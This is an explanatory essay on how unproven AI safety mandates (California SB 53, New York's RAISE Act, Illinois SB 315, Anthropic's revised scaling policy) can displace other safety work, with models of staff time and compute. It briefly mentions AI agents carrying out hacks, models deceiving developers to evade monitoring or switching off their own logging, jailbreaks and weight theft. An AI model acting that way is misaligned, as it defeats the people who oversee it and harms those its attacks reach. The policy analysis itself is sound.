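# Opportunity costs of imposing unproven safety practices on AI developers

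## What does an unproven safety requirement cost besides money?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2025, legislators in California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest of them to publish safety frameworks (written policies on which model capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and what it will do about them), to report accidents and, in Illinois, to hire outside auditors. The European Union has a code of practice with similar contents, and the major developers had written their own frameworks before any of the three states acted. Supporters expect these measures to make accidents rarer, but so far hardly anyone has measured whether they do. The measures also take people, money and computing power that a developer could put to other uses, some of which would also make accidents rarer.

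The opportunity cost of a requirement is the value of the best other use of the resources that go into meeting it. This differs from the compliance cost, which is the total cost to a developer of meeting the requirement, including staff time, outside services and delay.

A researcher on a developer's safety team might spend a week writing a risk report for a state office. The compliance cost is her salary for the week, the lawyer's hours reviewing the draft, and the cost of any delay to the product. The company's accountants could calculate all of this, but they have no record of what she would have done instead, which determines the opportunity cost. If she would have tested whether the company's monitoring software notices when a model switches off its own logging, the opportunity cost is whatever that test would have found, which might be a serious flaw or nothing. If she would have helped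 the sales team with a presentation, the compliance cost is the same but no safety work is lost.

Displaced work is safety work that a developer skips or postpones because a requirement took its resources. It is the part of the opportunity cost that affects whether a safety rule makes anyone safer. Postponed work counts because a vulnerability that the team finds in June instead of May stays open a month longer.

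### What "unproven" means

A practice is unproven if there is a plausible reason to think it works but no measured effect on accidents or harm in the setting where a law or policy requires it. The word describes the evidence, so an unproven practice may still work, just as an untested smoke alarm may.

The first year of California's SB 53, the earliest of the state laws, shows that a single accident can say little about whether a safety requirement works. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover a 2026 hack by AI agents made by OpenAI. The hack is good evidence that the law's scope was narrow, but almost no evidence on whether a mandatory safety framework prevents the accidents within that scope. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), an archived copy of the statute, a loss of control is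 a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify if this materially raises catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 targets catastrophic risk, meaning a model's contribution to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. Proof that a practice prevents such incidents is understandably scarce, because regulators would have to wait for the incidents to happen before they had a statistical record. Some of the law's requirements also generate the evidence that critics find missing. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must compile an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents the law as a way to build an evidence base for later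 regulation. These are serious reasons to require a practice before it is proven. They raise the benefit one might expect from the practice, but they don't establish what it displaces.

### What developers must do as of December 2026

The main duties come from five places:

- California's SB 53 obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, to issue a transparency report with each new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.
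- New York's RAISE Act, in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats the framework duty, cuts the reporting window to 72 hours, and makes large developers file an ownership statement and pay a share of the supervising office's costs.
- Illinois SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), follows the same template and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party.
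- The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure their models and, with exceptions, bring in outside evaluators.
- Companies' own safety frameworks commit each developer to whatever thresholds, tests and safeguards it has chosen to write down.

Of the three state laws, only California's is in force, having taken effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's law and the first provisions of the Illinois law take effect on January 1, 2027, and the Illinois framework and audit duties begin in January 2028. In all three states, the heavier duties apply only to developers above set levels of computing power and revenue.

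Most of these duties require developers to disclose information, through transparency reports, incident reports, ownership statements and periodic summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. A developer with weak precautions can meet these disclosure duties by describing the precautions accurately.

The framework duty is harder to classify because it requires a large developer to act but lets the developer decide what the action will be. The developer must carry out its framework as well as publish it, and in New York the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a developer breaks its own rules. Gluck observed in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, that SB 53 does not explicitly mandate any specific test. Promises a company made before 2026 have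 therefore become legal obligations, so a company that promised little has little to carry out.

The Illinois audit rule requires action outright, as does the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them and report incidents, and the EU's voluntary code fills in the detail. Developers who sign the code can go without an outside evaluator if their model resembles one that is already safe enough or if they cannot find adequate experts, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine such regimes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

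The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act went further, forbidding developers to deploy a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough specificity (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended text drops that ban and leaves an administrative restriction, which bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current ownership statement and a paid-up fee.

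The developments since October 2026 are proposals and a lawsuit, and none has created a new duty yet. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom of California released an expert panel's recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing through training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The recommendations would also let officials order an emergency shutdown and would cut the window for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Legislators can propose bills on these measures once they return on December 7. In the same week that Newsom released the recommendations, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.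 Two California laws from September, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate who may audit AI systems but do not require developers to commission an audit (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*).

Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI laws by late November, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that stricter state rules would survive it. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for companies that use AI to help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

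If these proposals pass, the balance of requirements will shift from disclosure towards action. Reports need writers and lawyers, whereas testing a model at every stage of its training needs engineers and computing power, which safety research also needs.

### The basic comparison

Whether an unproven requirement improves safety on balance depends on three quantities:

net safety effect = pB − V

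Here p is the chance that the practice works, B is the reduction in risk if it does, and V is the reduction in risk that the displaced work would have achieved. B and V must be in the same unit, such as percentage points off the yearly chance of a serious accident.

Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Suppose an audit has one chance in four of working and would, if it worked, take 2 percentage points off that yearly chance. Then pB is half a point. If the engineers who prepare for the audit would otherwise have achieved a reduction of 0.3 points, the requirement gains 0.2 points on balance. If they would have achieved 0.8, it loses 0.3, and the company is more dangerous for having had the audit, even if everyone involved did the job properly. (The value of p at which gain and loss cancel is the break-even probability.)

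V is also an expected value, because the displaced research might have failed. Diverting engineers for a month doesn't reduce safety if they would have spent that month on a dead end. Discounting the audit for uncertainty while assuming the research would have delivered everything its proposal promised biases the comparison against the audit.

But p also has to account for the ways people can follow a procedure without improving safety. One is surface compliance, where a developer meets the letter of a requirement without achieving its intended safety effect. Transparency reports could drift "toward boilerplate" in this way, a possibility raised in the Brookings piece. Another is safety clutter, which means activities carried out in the name of safety that don't make operations safer.

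V is near zero if the resources were idle or came from outside safety work. If a developer pays for its audit out of the advertising budget and staffs it with newly hired accountants, it has a compliance cost and may lose some sales, but its safety researchers can continue their work. In that case, even a practice that is unlikely to work has a positive expected effect on safety. V can also be negative. A requirement might push a company to set up a testing team that goes on to do useful research of its own. This is crowding in, an increase in a developer's other safety work, while crowding out is a reduction in that work.

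A developer might have done some of the required work anyway. This business-as-usual share displaces nothing and adds no safety, so it drops out of both V and B. It may be large under the present laws. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 a finding that the major developers had already adopted and published frameworks voluntarily. The Brookings analysis likewise describes much of the law as codifying what big companies already claim to do, and reports that Anthropic said its own practices largely matched the requirements. The law even lets a developer put the required disclosures in its system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model.

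Developers may not do everything they claim to do, though. According to the same finding, some developers' reporting is inconsistent or insufficient. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which CSIS cites, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A rule requiring such tests would probably create a good deal of new work for the other four, so it could improve safety more at those companies but also displace more of their other work.

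### Where displacement happens, and who objects to it

The researcher's week is an example of staff time diverted from other work. Mandatory evaluations can also use up money and computing power that a company had set aside for safety experiments. The loss may also fall outside the company, as when a smaller firm with a safer design stays out of the market because it cannot afford the procedures.

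Critics of regulation have mostly emphasized the last of these, usually out of concern for something other than safety. Joshua Levine's *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the opportunity cost as the projects that a limited research budget leaves unfunded. Levine is concerned with products, breakthroughs and economic growth, and he argues that large firms with legal and compliance teams absorb new rules more easily than startups and open-source developers can. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned at a panel on December 1 that inconsistent state rules could burden smaller businesses most and drive some services out of some states, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Market-minded institutes do not all agree on what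 policy should follow. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

Levine's opportunity cost includes much more than V. He counts slower adoption of AI as a loss, but someone who fears accidents might count part of that slowdown as a gain. His conclusion may be right for opportunity cost as he defines it, but it cannot be used as an estimate of lost safety work.

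The argument takes a different form for people who work on safety inside the labs. An engineer there could want much stricter laws and still object to one that takes her team off monitoring for a month to document how monitoring works. Her objection would be directly about V.

The companies' public positions are a poor guide to how common that objection is. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI and Google did not oppose it. Mandatory outside evaluation met far more resistance. Earlier versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act included it, but legislators removed it from both amid industry opposition, according to CSIS. That resistance could come from companies worried about displaced safety work or from companies that would rather "grade their own homework", in the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's phrase.

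## Which safety work do compliance duties take staff away from?

A developer can buy some kinds of compliance, for example by hiring a lawyer to prepare New York's ownership statement and paying the fee that goes with it. A risk assessment is harder to buy, because whoever writes it has to know how a model could cause harm, which tests would reveal the danger, and whether the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker. The people at a company who know this are often the ones who build the tests and the safeguards. Their time is scarce, and even with a larger budget the company can't hire many more of them before the next deadline.

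Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, illustrates how much specialist judgment goes into such documents. It has Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has to cover what the models can do, how those abilities could lead to a catastrophe, how well the safeguards address each threat, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. An editor can assemble the text, but if a model fails a test of its ability to help make a weapon, it takes research to judge whether the model lacks the ability or the testers didn't push it hard enough.

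The safety work most at risk of losing staff time is probably the work most closely related to the reports: designing tests for dangerous capabilities, building safeguards against misuse, monitoring models inside the company and securing its systems. A researcher who studies the theory of how neural networks learn is less likely to spend a week on a filing, because she can answer fewer of the questions in it.

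### How many specialists there are

According to a count posted online in September 2025, about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety worldwide, double the same author's estimate for 2022. Another 500 or so worked on governance and advocacy. The count listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta.

These figures are rough. The author found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. The count lists one university center with 10 people, although a member put the number closer to 18, and it includes another group twice. It also leaves out people who do safety work at organizations that don't describe themselves as safety organizations.

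Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) gives a much larger figure for the labs. It counts roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. That is about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI has about 200 of the 373 and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. The xAI figure fits the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

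OpenAI's safety staff numbered 15 in one count and 200 in another six months later. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of safety staff rather than from hiring, and Mentat points out that Olson gives a total without defining the term. A narrow count might include only researchers who publish on alignment, while a broad one might add people who run evaluations, investigate misuse or write policy. Estimating displacement requires knowing how many people could do both the risk assessment and the research it would interrupt, and nobody seems to have counted them.

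Reports take up a larger share of a small team's time because much of the work in a report doesn't shrink with the team. Suppose a hypothetical company publishes four risk reports a year, each taking five person-months of specialist work. Those 20 person-months are about 4% of the year's work for a team of 40, but more than half for a team of three. Even in the larger team, the average can hide a heavy load on a few people. If the same five people write every report, each of them loses a third of the year.

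Hiring outside evaluators shifts the staff shortage to those evaluators. The 2025 count included 31 people at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, 19 at Apollo Research, which does similar work, and 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute. These are three of the best-known evaluators, and together they have about 100 people. Anthropic has argued that broad external review of its reports isn't yet feasible because there are no well-established organizations to do it. If yearly audits like those in Illinois became common, auditors would have to recruit from this group, from the labs, or from people with less experience.

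### What Anthropic's old policy did to its priorities

Anthropic has given the most detailed account of a safety requirement diverting safety staff. The first version of its safety policy, in September 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic said it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

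On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company calls "not hard commitments". Anthropic attributes the change to competition, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

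Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy and defended it in a long blog post, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, an AI governance research center. Karnofsky had helped devise the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on this one. He accepts the company's argument about competition, but his main reason for the change is that the old policy had design flaws. One flaw he sees is that burdensome requirements with modest benefits can pull people who care about safety away from what should be their top priorities, because those people tend to do much of the work that a safety policy creates.

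His most favorable example is Anthropic's defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that without the policy, or something very like it, Anthropic would now be less resistant to jailbreaks in this area. The policy was a major reason researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content.

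Much of the effort went into coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the live product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decided whether to grant exemptions, and worked with the partner companies that sell access to the models so that those companies ran the same filters. Many of these people had other work and their own views about what was dangerous. A Responsible Scaling Officer held regular meetings across departments to coordinate the work.

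Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort. More than nine months after Anthropic activated the protections, he saw no compelling evidence that the risk from novices was high or that it was low, despite a well-funded randomized trial whose results the company had not yet published. The filters made jailbreaks harder, but the reduction in risk, B, was still very uncertain. He also wonders whether the same effort would have been better spent on moderate protection across a wider range of topics.

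Karnofsky comes closest to naming displaced work when he discusses security. To reach the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network. A model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it, fill very large files, so these limits make copying them slower and give the security team more time to notice. Karnofsky considers the limits a pretty good bet, and he credits the policy with building up Anthropic's security capacity faster. But he fears that the company neglected ordinary security, the many small, unglamorous improvements that would help against a wide range of attacks.

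Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop even a technically sophisticated employee with authorized access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky calls unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders, and he believes Anthropic probably meets this weaker requirement even without the limits on outgoing data. If he is right, the company put a good deal of effort into limits that were insufficient under the first reading and unnecessary under the second. A clearer rule might have avoided some of that work.

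Preparation for the next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, went worse. The old policy said little about them, but people generally took them to require protecting the weights against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Researchers at RAND, whose scale of security levels Anthropic uses, had written that nobody could currently achieve the highest level.

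Staff could therefore pursue long shots that would probably waste resources, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. The work no longer had the urgency of the earlier push. Karnofsky also felt pressure over whether to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration could have forced a pause. It is harder to say what work this displaced, because he describes poor planning and lost focus but doesn't name a project that went undone.

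### A test for choosing targets

Karnofsky concludes that a public target works best if it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. A robustly beneficial target still looks like a good use of effort if events turn out differently than expected. The jailbreak target was ambitious and proved achievable, though he has doubts about its benefit. Some readers took the security standard to be achievable but unambitious, while others took it to be ambitious but out of reach. The ASL-4 and ASL-5 goals were far from achievable.

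When Anthropic's staff wrote the Roadmap, they considered the opportunity cost of each goal before committing to it. They asked who would have to take part, whether those people thought the goal was achievable, and in what circumstances the company might regret the promise because other work would have reduced risk more.

A legislature would struggle to judge whether a target is achievable, because it would need to know what a company's engineers could finish by a given date and what work they would set aside to do it. Under California's SB 53, the developer writes its own framework and can make that judgment itself. But the developer can also call a target unachievable when it is merely expensive, and outsiders will often be unable to tell the difference.

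### How far to trust the account

Karnofsky pushed for the new policy for about a year, so he is defending his own work, and his employer benefits from the looser terms. He does include a good deal that doesn't help his case. He credits the old policy with the jailbreak defenses and takes some of the blame for the emphasis on protecting model weights.

Others partly confirm this account. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, who thinks the original approach "leads to misprioritization and bad outcomes". Thomas isn't independent either, although he also faults Anthropic's staff, himself included, for presenting the commitments as firmer than they were. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accuses Anthropic of breaking its promises but called the old policy "obviously unworkable". His agreement is stronger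 evidence because he had no reason to be kind to the company. But he agreed only that Anthropic could never have kept to the policy, and didn't say whether it had taken researchers away from better work.

Neither Karnofsky nor Thomas reports staff hours. It isn't known how many people worked on the classifiers or the network limits, for how long, or which security fixes they postponed. The policy might have displaced a few weeks of work or several years. Researchers have measured staff time spent on compliance in hospitals, but no frontier developer appears to have published a comparable figure.

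Karnofsky mostly compares the required work with the safety work that a thoughtful team would otherwise have chosen. His critics doubt that the team would get to choose. The blogger thezvi worries that Anthropic will invest less in precautions now that it no longer has to stop if they are missing, and doubts that falling short of a list of aspirations would be embarrassing enough to replace that pressure. Karnofsky replies that avoiding annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews is still a strong incentive, and that people work harder towards a goal they can reach. He admits that nobody yet knows whether the Roadmap will be as effective.

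The jailbreak case partly supports the critics. If Anthropic built those defenses only because of the policy, the product engineers involved would probably have done product work otherwise, so V, the safety value of the displaced work, was close to zero for their share of the effort. V was higher for the security team, which would have done other security work. Anthropic acknowledges that the Roadmap's goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", so time freed from compliance may not go to safety.

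Firm commitments may also have attracted staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested to Thomas that Anthropic had used its commitments to recruit people worried about safety. Thomas thought that talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more, but he agreed that the policy "definitely played some role". A company that attracts more safety researchers can give safety more attention, but hiring them from other safety teams doesn't increase the number of safety researchers worldwide.

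Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but became more positive after studying it. They still think dropping the pause pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they object that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Among other things, they suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum number of staff, or a minimum investment, for the goals in its Roadmap, which would protect safety work that other duties might displace. If Anthropic also published the numbers, outsiders could see whether it was using the time it had freed as Karnofsky hoped.

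The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, called this a "moving goalpost", and urged Anthropic to reverse its change. Their complaint is about whether anyone can rely on a company's promises. Karnofsky could be right that the old policy used staff badly, and the reviewers could also be right that abandoning it did lasting damage to trust. Habryka roughly agrees with both.

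### From a voluntary policy to a law

Anthropic could rewrite its policy once it saw the problems, but the revision still took a year from Karnofsky's first proposal to adoption. A badly chosen legal requirement might last longer. However, a law can also bind competitors, which would weaken Anthropic's argument that a developer who pauses alone only falls behind.

Current state laws mostly require disclosure, while the problems Karnofsky describes came from requirements to reach a particular level of protection. He is enthusiastic about disclosure. Writing a public report on the ASL-3 safeguards forced staff to gather information from across the company, and he thinks this gave them a much better idea of where the defenses were weakest. Later, when someone proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The reporting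 seems to have improved the safety work in this case, so it is a small example of crowding in.

His account therefore counts more against the proposals for mandatory testing and baseline standards than against the reports that California already requires, but it doesn't show that those reports take little work. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to write Risk Reports as well as system cards. Williams and Freund find the contents of the Risk Reports broadly consistent with what developers must provide under SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, so much of the writing may be business as usual. But Anthropic also maintains a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, and somebody has to keep all these documents consistent.

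### What other developers and evaluators have said

Other developers have disclosed little about the time their staff spend on such work. In its reply to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said that its research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams coordinate closely when responding to safety incidents. Google DeepMind reported that it had fully implemented its framework. Neither answer included how long the work takes.

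A uniform testing rule could displace other work, as one of OpenAI's survey answers shows. OpenAI had not given its current model, GPT-5.5, extra training in dangerous tasks, such as designing biological agents, to see how capable it could become. It had tested versions that don't refuse requests and considered that enough, because outsiders cannot obtain the weights and retrain the model themselves. It did carry out the extra training, on biological and cyber tasks, for gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. A law requiring this training for every model would take up evaluators' time and computing power to test for a danger that OpenAI considers irrelevant to its closed models. OpenAI could be wrong, since someone might steal the weights.

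The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. In the same assessment, the companies did worst on existential safety, which includes technical research and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Paperwork taking people away from research could explain this, but so could the research being harder. The companies were already doing badly in that category before most of the deadlines existed.

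Evaluators face a similar choice about their own time. Chris Painter of METR said of the 2026 revision that Anthropic believes it needs to move into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk are not keeping up with what the models can do. If he is right, better tests are needed, and the people best placed to develop them are those who run the existing tests for each new report. A duty to test more often would leave these evaluators less time for that work, unless it also funded more evaluators and allowed time to train them.

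## Do requirements shrink or enlarge safety research budgets?

If a law makes a developer run dangerous-capability tests on every new model, how much other safety work they displace depends on where the company gets the staff and computing power to run them.

If a company's safety budget is fixed, each required test displaces other work by its safety team. The lost risk reduction is small if the team can drop its least useful project, but large if the tests need the same specialists as its most useful one.

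If a company's total budget is fixed but its safety budget is not, managers can meet a requirement with resources taken from product development or from serving customers. Safety research then continues, but the company releases its product later or provides a slower service.

The law may also require a company to enlarge its safety budget, by hiring more evaluators or renting more chips. But crowding in happens only if the part left for other safety work grows too. Suppose safety gets 5% of a company's computing power, the new tests take 3%, and the company raises the safety budget to 7%. The budget has grown by 40%, but the part left for other safety work has fallen from 5% to 4%.

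How quickly a budget can grow depends on what is scarce. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on the blog thezvi about the company's filing for a public share sale, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. It could afford almost any audit, but chips are harder to get. The company buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has less than its customers want, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Capacity bought at short notice typically costs more. If a testing requirement started next month, even a rich company would have to meet it with a nearly fixed stock of chips, whereas with two years' notice it could order more.

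### What one point of computing power is worth

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a developer divides its computing power. The model assumes that 50% initially goes to capability research (building stronger models), 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

If a required test takes one percentage point of the total, the damage depends heavily on who gives it up:

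| Source of the point | Starting share | Cut in its compute | Cut in its output under Gan's formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 5% | 20% | 5.3% less learning |
| Capability research | 50% | 2% | 1.0% slower progress |
| Customers | 45% | 2.2% | 1.1% less service value |

The losses in the last column are smaller because Gan assumes diminishing returns. He also assumes that half of safety learning needs no compute of its own, such as what a lab learns by studying models already in use. The rate of learning, relative to its starting level, is

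y = ½ + ½√(s/5)

where s is the safety share in percent. Cutting s from 5 to 4 gives y = 0.947, a loss of 5.3%. If all safety learning needed dedicated compute, the loss would be 10.6%.

Taking the point from safety research causes a proportional loss of output about five times as large as taking it from either of the others. The example shows why it matters whether a company pays for required tests out of its safety budget. It doesn't show which budget companies use, and Gan's results don't cover cuts to safety research, because he never lets its share fall below 5%.

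### Who should pay for more safety compute

Gan asks where a regulator who wants more safety research should find the compute. His model covers an 18-month period in which AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. At full speed, the chance that humans permanently lose control during this period is 75%. The regulator wants to make that chance as low as possible, but can't reduce customers' service by more than a set amount or delay any milestone by more than 12 months.

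If the compute comes from customers, they lose service immediately, but nothing is delayed. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their share but get better models later. Each percentage point taken from research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. It also delays when capability research finishes and frees its chips for other uses.

In exchange, safety researchers have more time to learn before each new capability arrives. But the lab also spends longer at each level of capability, and a model in use can cause harm on any day. Under Gan's baseline assumptions, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, so a unit of safety compute reduces the danger 25% more if it is taken from capability research than from customers.

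Whether that is worth the delay depends on the cost to customers. Capability research is the cheaper source if

R₁/C₁ > R₂/C₂

where R is the reduction in danger from one more unit of safety compute and C is the value of the service that customers lose. The subscript 1 is for compute taken from capability research and 2 is for compute taken from customers. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

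If all the freed chips can serve customers once capability research is finished, customers lose a lot of service from any delay to that research. Taking compute from research then reduces hazard by 0.062 per unit of lost service, compared with 0.084 for taking it from customers, so the compute should come from customers. If none of the freed chips can serve customers, perhaps because the company built them for training, customers lose much less from a delay. The figure for research rises to 0.111, and research should give up compute too. Taking compute from research reduces hazard more per unit of lost service than taking it from customers only when customers' share of compute after the period ends is below 63.5%.

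In this model, raising the safety share of compute from 5% to 14.8% throughout, by taking compute from customers, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Spending 25.8% at first and 5% later takes the same amount from customers but cuts the chance to 52.1%, because knowledge gained early protects against all the danger that follows. A requirement that only postpones safety research can therefore do serious harm if that research would have come early.

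### How far the answer rests on assumptions

The 75% chance and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says they aren't estimates. Gan also uses that example to set the productivity of safety research, so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%.

Changing some of these numbers has little effect on his answer about who should pay. Lowering the initial chance of catastrophe to 25% doesn't move the dividing line, and setting the period anywhere from 9 to 36 months moves it by less than 3 percentage points.

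The value of customer services matters much more. Gan assumes that their value rises with the square root of their quantity, so quadrupling the quantity doubles the value. If value rises with the fourth root instead, the dividing line rises to 240%, and capability research should always give up some compute, because customers can't receive more than 100% of it. If value rises with the three-quarters power, the line falls to 43%, and customers should give up compute even if they can't use any of the freed chips. Nobody has measured which of these curves is right over the long run.

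If the safety research is only a tenth as productive as assumed, slowing capability research reduces the danger less than taking the compute from customers does, because the extra months of exposure outweigh what the safety team learns in that time. Likewise, a required test adds to safety knowledge in Gan's sense only if somebody learns something from it that makes later models less dangerous, and repeating last quarter's test may add nothing.

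Gan models a single lab that has no aims of its own, so it never tries to get around the rule. He also assumes that the regulator can see what each chip is doing. In practice, safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, and some work is both.

### Where the 73% figure comes from

In Gan's model, some of the compute for safety requirements should come from capability research once that research uses more than 64% of a lab's compute, whatever customers could do with the freed chips. He argues that Anthropic has probably passed this point, because at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers.

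The figure comes from the registration statement Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in those six months, of which $2.38 billion, or 27%, went to serving paying customers. The other 73% was $6.57 billion.

Not all of that is capability research. By the outlet's estimate, up to $640 million went on free access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Subtracting that leaves $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and the company's own use of its models. This includes safety research, which took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Subtracting 6% from the $5.93 billion lowers the share to about 62%, which is below Gan's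 64%. Subtracting the company's internal use would lower it further.

The true share could be higher, since the amounts for paying and free customers are upper limits, but Gan acknowledges that it could also be below 64%. If it is, his answer for Anthropic again depends on how many of the freed chips could serve customers. The split also changes quickly, and a year earlier paying customers accounted for as much as 44% of the company's compute spending.

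### When a poor measure uses up a company's willingness

Even with plenty of money and chips for a precaution, a developer may refuse it because it would slow the company down or make the product worse. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, describes a developer who will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Redwood calls this limit the developer's safety budget. Anyone who wants more safety can either persuade the developer to raise the limit or invent precautions that achieve more for the same loss of usefulness.

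In this model, an inefficient requirement can displace better precautions even if it takes no time from the safety team. Imagine a company that will accept a 5% slowdown and spends it on three measures:

- monitoring its AI agents, which slows work by 2% and takes 0.4 percentage points off the yearly chance of a serious accident
- tighter access controls, which slow work by 1% and take off 0.2 points
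- isolated test environments, which slow work by 2% and take off another 0.2 points

A new law then requires approval paperwork that slows work by 2% and reduces risk by only 0.05 points. If the company still won't accept a total slowdown of more than 5%, it drops the isolated test environments, and the total risk reduction falls from 0.8 points to 0.65. If it accepts a 7% slowdown because the law leaves it no choice, the total risk reduction rises to 0.85 points.

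The model fits best when the developer shares the safety advocate's beliefs but is in a race, perhaps with a less careful competitor a year behind. That developer will choose whatever reduces risk most for a given loss of usefulness. The model can also fit a developer who cares less about safety but has to satisfy employees who care more. If valued staff threaten to quit, they can choose which concessions to ask for and see whether the company makes them.

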